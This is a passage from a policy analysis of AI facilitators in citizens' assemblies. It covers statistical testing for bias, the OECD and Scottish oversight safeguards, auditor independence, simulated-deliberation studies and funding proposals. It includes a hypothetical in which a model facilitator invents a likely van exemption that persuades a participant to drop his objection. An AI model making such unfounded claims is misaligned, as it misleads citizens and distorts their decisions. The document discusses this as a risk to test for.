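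Control groups without a facilitator reveal leans that every model shares, which mixing models or rewording the prompt can't do. But they can't separate a lean from the ordinary effects of facilitation, such as giving quiet people a turn. If the question has a correct answer, the organizer can see whether the AI helped, but a question about a road charge has none. The control groups may also follow a dominant participant. Alsobay and colleagues also tested a human facilitator and a written message, so they didn't rely on one comparison. Asking participants can't replace these comparisons, because they reported similar influence over the decision in all four conditions.

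The main difficulty is size. With 20 groups of ten in each condition, evenly divided opinion and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 200 × 1.9) ≈ 13.5 points

Adjusting for initial opinions might reduce this to about 10, which is still twice the bias the organizer is looking for. Combining several events would help only if they asked the same question or if independent coders classified each proposal by its political direction. Otherwise a lean toward one proposal and a lean against another would cancel in the average.

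An organizer can assign human facilitators to a random subset of groups and compare those groups with the ones the model leads. This measures the model against the realistic alternative, a human facilitator, rather than against no facilitator. The difference still depends on which facilitators the organizer hired. If ten facilitators have a typical bias of 5 points and their biases have a correlation of 0.1, their average bias is typically about 2.2 points, so the organizer couldn't attribute a 2-point difference to the model even with unlimited participants. With ten participants in each of the ten human-led groups, the margin of error is about 16 points.

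Comparing AI-led groups with human-led ones would not reveal a bias that models and people share. There is some reason to expect such a bias, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters were too confident that an event would happen. For questions decided before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but this covered only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions. If a model picked up its bias from educated writers, and the organizer's facilitators came from the same background, both sets of groups would move in the same direction. The organizer would find no difference between them and might conclude that neither the model nor the facilitators were biased.

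## Which safeguards work when a model facilitates or a developer pays

Comparing groups can't reveal a bias they all share, so organizers need somebody outside the process to look for it. Under the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* (2020), a team at arm's length from the sponsor runs the process and has the final say on how it works. The principles also require the sponsor to disclose who pays, and the organizers to publish the agendas, briefing materials, recordings of speakers and recruitment method. Members decide the wording of their recommendations. The principles recommend an oversight board of people with different views only "depending on the context", and they don't give it a veto.

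The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) define an independent evaluator as someone who has no conflict of interest on the issue, took no part in designing or running the process, and is independent of those who did. Evaluators should also get recordings and controlled access to small groups. The OECD wrote the guidelines for public authorities, and even those authorities can ignore them. According to Climate Assembly UK, for example, parliamentary staff oversaw and signed off all its work on behalf of the sponsoring committees.

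### What oversight achieved in Scotland

Scotland's climate assembly, which met online during the Covid-19 pandemic, had a Stewarding Group drawn from a broad range of interests. The group's task was to ensure balance and legitimacy, according to the assembly's *Stewarding Group*. Government social researchers and an academic from Newcastle University evaluated the assembly in the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*.

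The group wrote the assembly's question in a half-day session that worked well. Its members disagreed about how closely to follow existing climate law, and those from Extinction Rebellion left before the assembly opened, partly because they thought the organizers were closing down the discussion. The group had less control during the assembly. Organizers made design decisions shortly before many of the weekends, which left little time to check them. Some of those involved told the Scottish Government researchers that they didn't know whether the secretariat, staffed largely by seconded civil servants, or the design team had the final say. Facilitators sometimes recorded assembly members' contributions wrongly, and the errors sometimes went unnoticed.

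The evaluators did not assess in depth whether these arrangements were effective, so nobody knows how much the group changed the recommendations. Their account suggests that a board can influence what organizers settle months ahead, such as the question, but has little effect on what they decide the week before. An AI facilitator writes its contributions during the discussion, when a board has no chance to review them.

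### Which safeguards transfer

The table gives the assumption behind each safeguard and whether it holds when a model facilitates or a developer pays. These judgments are inferences from how the safeguards work, since nobody seems to have tested the same safeguard with both human and AI facilitators, or with both public and company sponsors.

| Safeguard | Assumption | A model facilitates | The governed company sponsors |
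|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group | Reviewers see what participants will see | Fails for replies written during the discussion | Holds if the company's critics are members and see the options before anyone drops one |
| Open expert selection | Members can get the speakers they ask for | Weaker if members ask the model instead | Weaker, because the company employs many of the experts and holds the data |
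| Member-written recommendations | Members can tell what a text leaves out | Weaker if the model discards drafts that members never see | Holds for the wording, but the company still sets the question |
| Facilitator training | Supervisors can correct bad habits, and the remaining ones differ between facilitators | Testing has to replace it, because one lean reaches every group | Fails if the company supplies the model, since it has then trained the facilitator |
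| Duty to respond | Somebody can penalize silence | Holds | Fails unless a law or contract creates the duty |
| Independent evaluation | The evaluator has full access and no stake | Stronger, with complete transcripts and a copy of the model | Fails if the company chooses the evaluator |

### An approved booklet and improvised replies

Suppose a city uses one model to lead 40 small groups on its driving charge. An advisory group of shopkeepers, drivers and bus users approves an 8,000-word booklet. In each of four sessions, the model writes 30 replies of about 60 words to every group:

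unapproved words per participant = 4 × 30 × 60 = 7,200

Participants read almost as much unapproved text as approved text. In one group, a plumber asks whether he would have to pay for his van. The city hasn't decided on exemptions, but the model replies that most small businesses would probably get one, and he drops his objection. The advisory group would have deleted that claim from the booklet.

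A human facilitator could make the same mistake, but organizers can train facilitators to refer factual questions to the experts. Forty human facilitators are also unlikely to all invent the same exemption, whereas one model facilitating every group might repeat it in each.

The advisory group could approve the model's instructions, restrict its factual answers to the booklet and read a random sample of its replies from trial discussions. If reviewers read 300 replies and object to none, they can be 95% confident that the rate of objectionable replies is below about 1%:

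3 / 300 = 1%

The event would produce 40 × 4 × 30 = 4,800 replies, so up to 48 could still be objectionable. The calculation also assumes that real participants ask the same sorts of questions as those in the trials.

### A company that chooses its own evaluator

Suppose a developer sponsors a deliberation about its chatbot, and five competent firms would score the process at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If an outside body chose a firm by lottery, the average score would be 6. A developer that has read the firms' earlier reports can hire the one that would give an 8, which adds two points without anyone lying. Firms that want the next contract also learn which reports get them hired.

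AI safety audits raise the same problem. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a partial remedy in a draft US law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would license auditors, and each developer would have to hire one. If licensing excluded the most lenient firm in the example, the developer could still choose the one that would give a 7. The developer would lose this advantage if someone else chose the auditor. The OECD cites a precedent from Ireland, where the Irish Research Council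 awarded the contract to evaluate the citizens' assembly and the prime minister's department paid for it.

Scottish government researchers evaluated an assembly that the government had sponsored, working with an academic whose university paid for his time (Scotland's Climate Assembly said that this collaboration ensured independence). They still reported the facilitators' errors and criticized the government's response, so a sponsor's involvement doesn't always produce a flattering report. But whoever sets the scope of an evaluation can protect a sponsor without changing any findings. For example, an evaluator of a company's forum could report honestly on the discussions but never examine who chose the question.

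### Testing a facilitator before use

An AI facilitator is in some ways easier to inspect than a person. Evaluators of an earlier Scottish assembly analysed recordings and transcripts from a sample of small groups, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*. When a model facilitates in writing, the organizer can keep every word and every rejected draft at almost no cost. Under the OECD's principles, small-group discussions should stay private, so the organizer could give the full record to evaluators in confidence and publish only the model's instructions and the evaluators' findings.

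The organizer can also keep the facilitator's model and instructions the same from the first test to the final vote. Evaluators could then replay a disputed discussion to see whether the model summarizes it the same way. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the organizer has to trust the developer not to change it. The organizer can avoid this by choosing a model whose files anybody can download and keeping a copy.

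The greatest advantage is the number of trials. Testers can have other language models play the participants and run thousands of discussions before any citizen arrives. Suppose they compare two sets of instructions in 10,000 simulated discussions each, and coders record whether each summary favours the driving charge. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 10,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

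No one could measure a difference that small in a real event. Testers could also insert a false claim or have one participant insult another, then check how the facilitator reacts.

This precision applies only to the simulated groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups with a real deliberative poll held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party from a real respondent's survey record. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers repeated this with six language models. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

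| Stage | Real panel | Simulated panels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. The agents' opinions also moved for reasons unrelated to the discussion. In a separate test on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues hid the other speakers' contributions from each agent, and in five of the six models the groups reached nearly the same opinions as when agents could see them. When the researchers showed agents in the reactor test an opposing argument labelled as their own earlier statement, 81% to 93% changed sides.

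The simulated debate was much more limited than the real one, which lasted three days and had experts and moderators. The study also had no AI facilitator, so it did not test whether simulated groups can predict a facilitator's effect. But agents that fail to match people's starting opinions and respond so strongly to a label are a poor guide to how far a summary would move real people. If a facilitator slants its summaries in simulation, the organizer has good reason to fix or replace it. Finding no slant shows only that the facilitator behaved well in the situations tested.

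Other work recommends similarly limited uses of simulated discussion. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) treats it as a cheap pilot before researchers bring in real participants. *AGORA* (2026), a study of transit planning, uses it to see how results change with the rules, and aims at "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism". In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace citizens altogether.

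For events with real people, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends that developers of deliberation platforms submit to independent evaluation and make AI help optional. Making it optional respects people who distrust AI, but it weakens the evaluation because people who choose AI help may differ from those who refuse it. Randomly assigning AI help among people willing to accept either arrangement would solve this problem.

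### Proposals for independence

One proposal is to send the developer's money through a third party, so that the people running the deliberation don't depend on the company's approval. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with corporate members, does something similar for its general budget. According to *Regulating Reality* (2025), written by one of its employees, it classifies its main corporate funding as contributions not earmarked for any programme, to keep funders from influencing its agenda. A company that dislikes a result could still stop giving the following year. Paying for several deliberations in advance would reduce that risk. No developer seems to have funded a deliberation about its own models in this way.

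Critics think the problem goes beyond individual payments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI companies already fund research on AI and democracy, so even an independent fund might hire people whose earlier work the companies had paid for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should build the alternative to company rule-making, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. But civil society groups also need money, and the Peterson Foundation's role in the 2010 budget forums shows that a charitable funder can be as controversial as a company.

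A second proposal is for someone other than the developer to commission the deliberation. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, argues that Anthropic's experiment showed public input was possible, but that careful work can't give a company's document democratic authority. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

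*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers the most detailed plan. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organizations and petitions with 100,000 signatures. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that required it. This would give the council a power that participants in company forums lack, because refusing would cost a developer money.

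CAISI, however, would probably have a central role in compiling and checking the council's training materials, and would analyse the submissions and recommend reviews. Its judgement would reach every council member, and it is part of a government that buys the models. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls dependence on sponsors and organizing committees the major weakness of citizens' assemblies in general. Replacing a company with a public body removes the commercial interest but not this dependence.

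Public sponsors can have a stake too. In a recent trial, Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how their local government should use AI. After three weekends, the residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. No AI company commissioned the assembly, but the county was asking about its own conduct, much as a developer does when it asks about its own models. One difference is that residents can vote county politicians out.

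A third proposal is to use a facilitator from a different developer, so that the sponsor's own model does not summarize criticism of the sponsor. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* raises the underlying problem for constitutions that language models help to write. If one model produces the only draft, the company that built the model influences all of it. A team of models might leave a useful record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all. A rival's model could be biased against the sponsor, and models from different companies tend to make the same errors and probably share a bias toward the industry's growth. Using another developer's model is therefore an easy precaution against one company's bias, but the facilitator still needs testing. The company forums on Stanford's platform had no AI facilitator, so they haven't tried this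 proposal.

The last proposal, to publish reasons for every declined recommendation, has been used the most. OpenAI explained some of its refusals in 2025, though no rule required it to. In Scotland, the law gave ministers six months to reply, according to the Scottish Government report. The reply was comprehensive, but the evaluators found it hard to identify what the assembly had changed. About a third of the recommendations broadly matched existing or planned policy, and over a third included measures that the government would not take forward. Members' confidence that the government took them seriously fell after they received the reply.

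The evaluators suggested a "you said, we did" format, which would make vague answers easier to spot. A developer could list each recommendation with its decision, the reason, the date of any change and whether it had already planned that change. An outside evaluator could check that last point against internal documents from before the deliberation, if the company agreed in advance to provide them.
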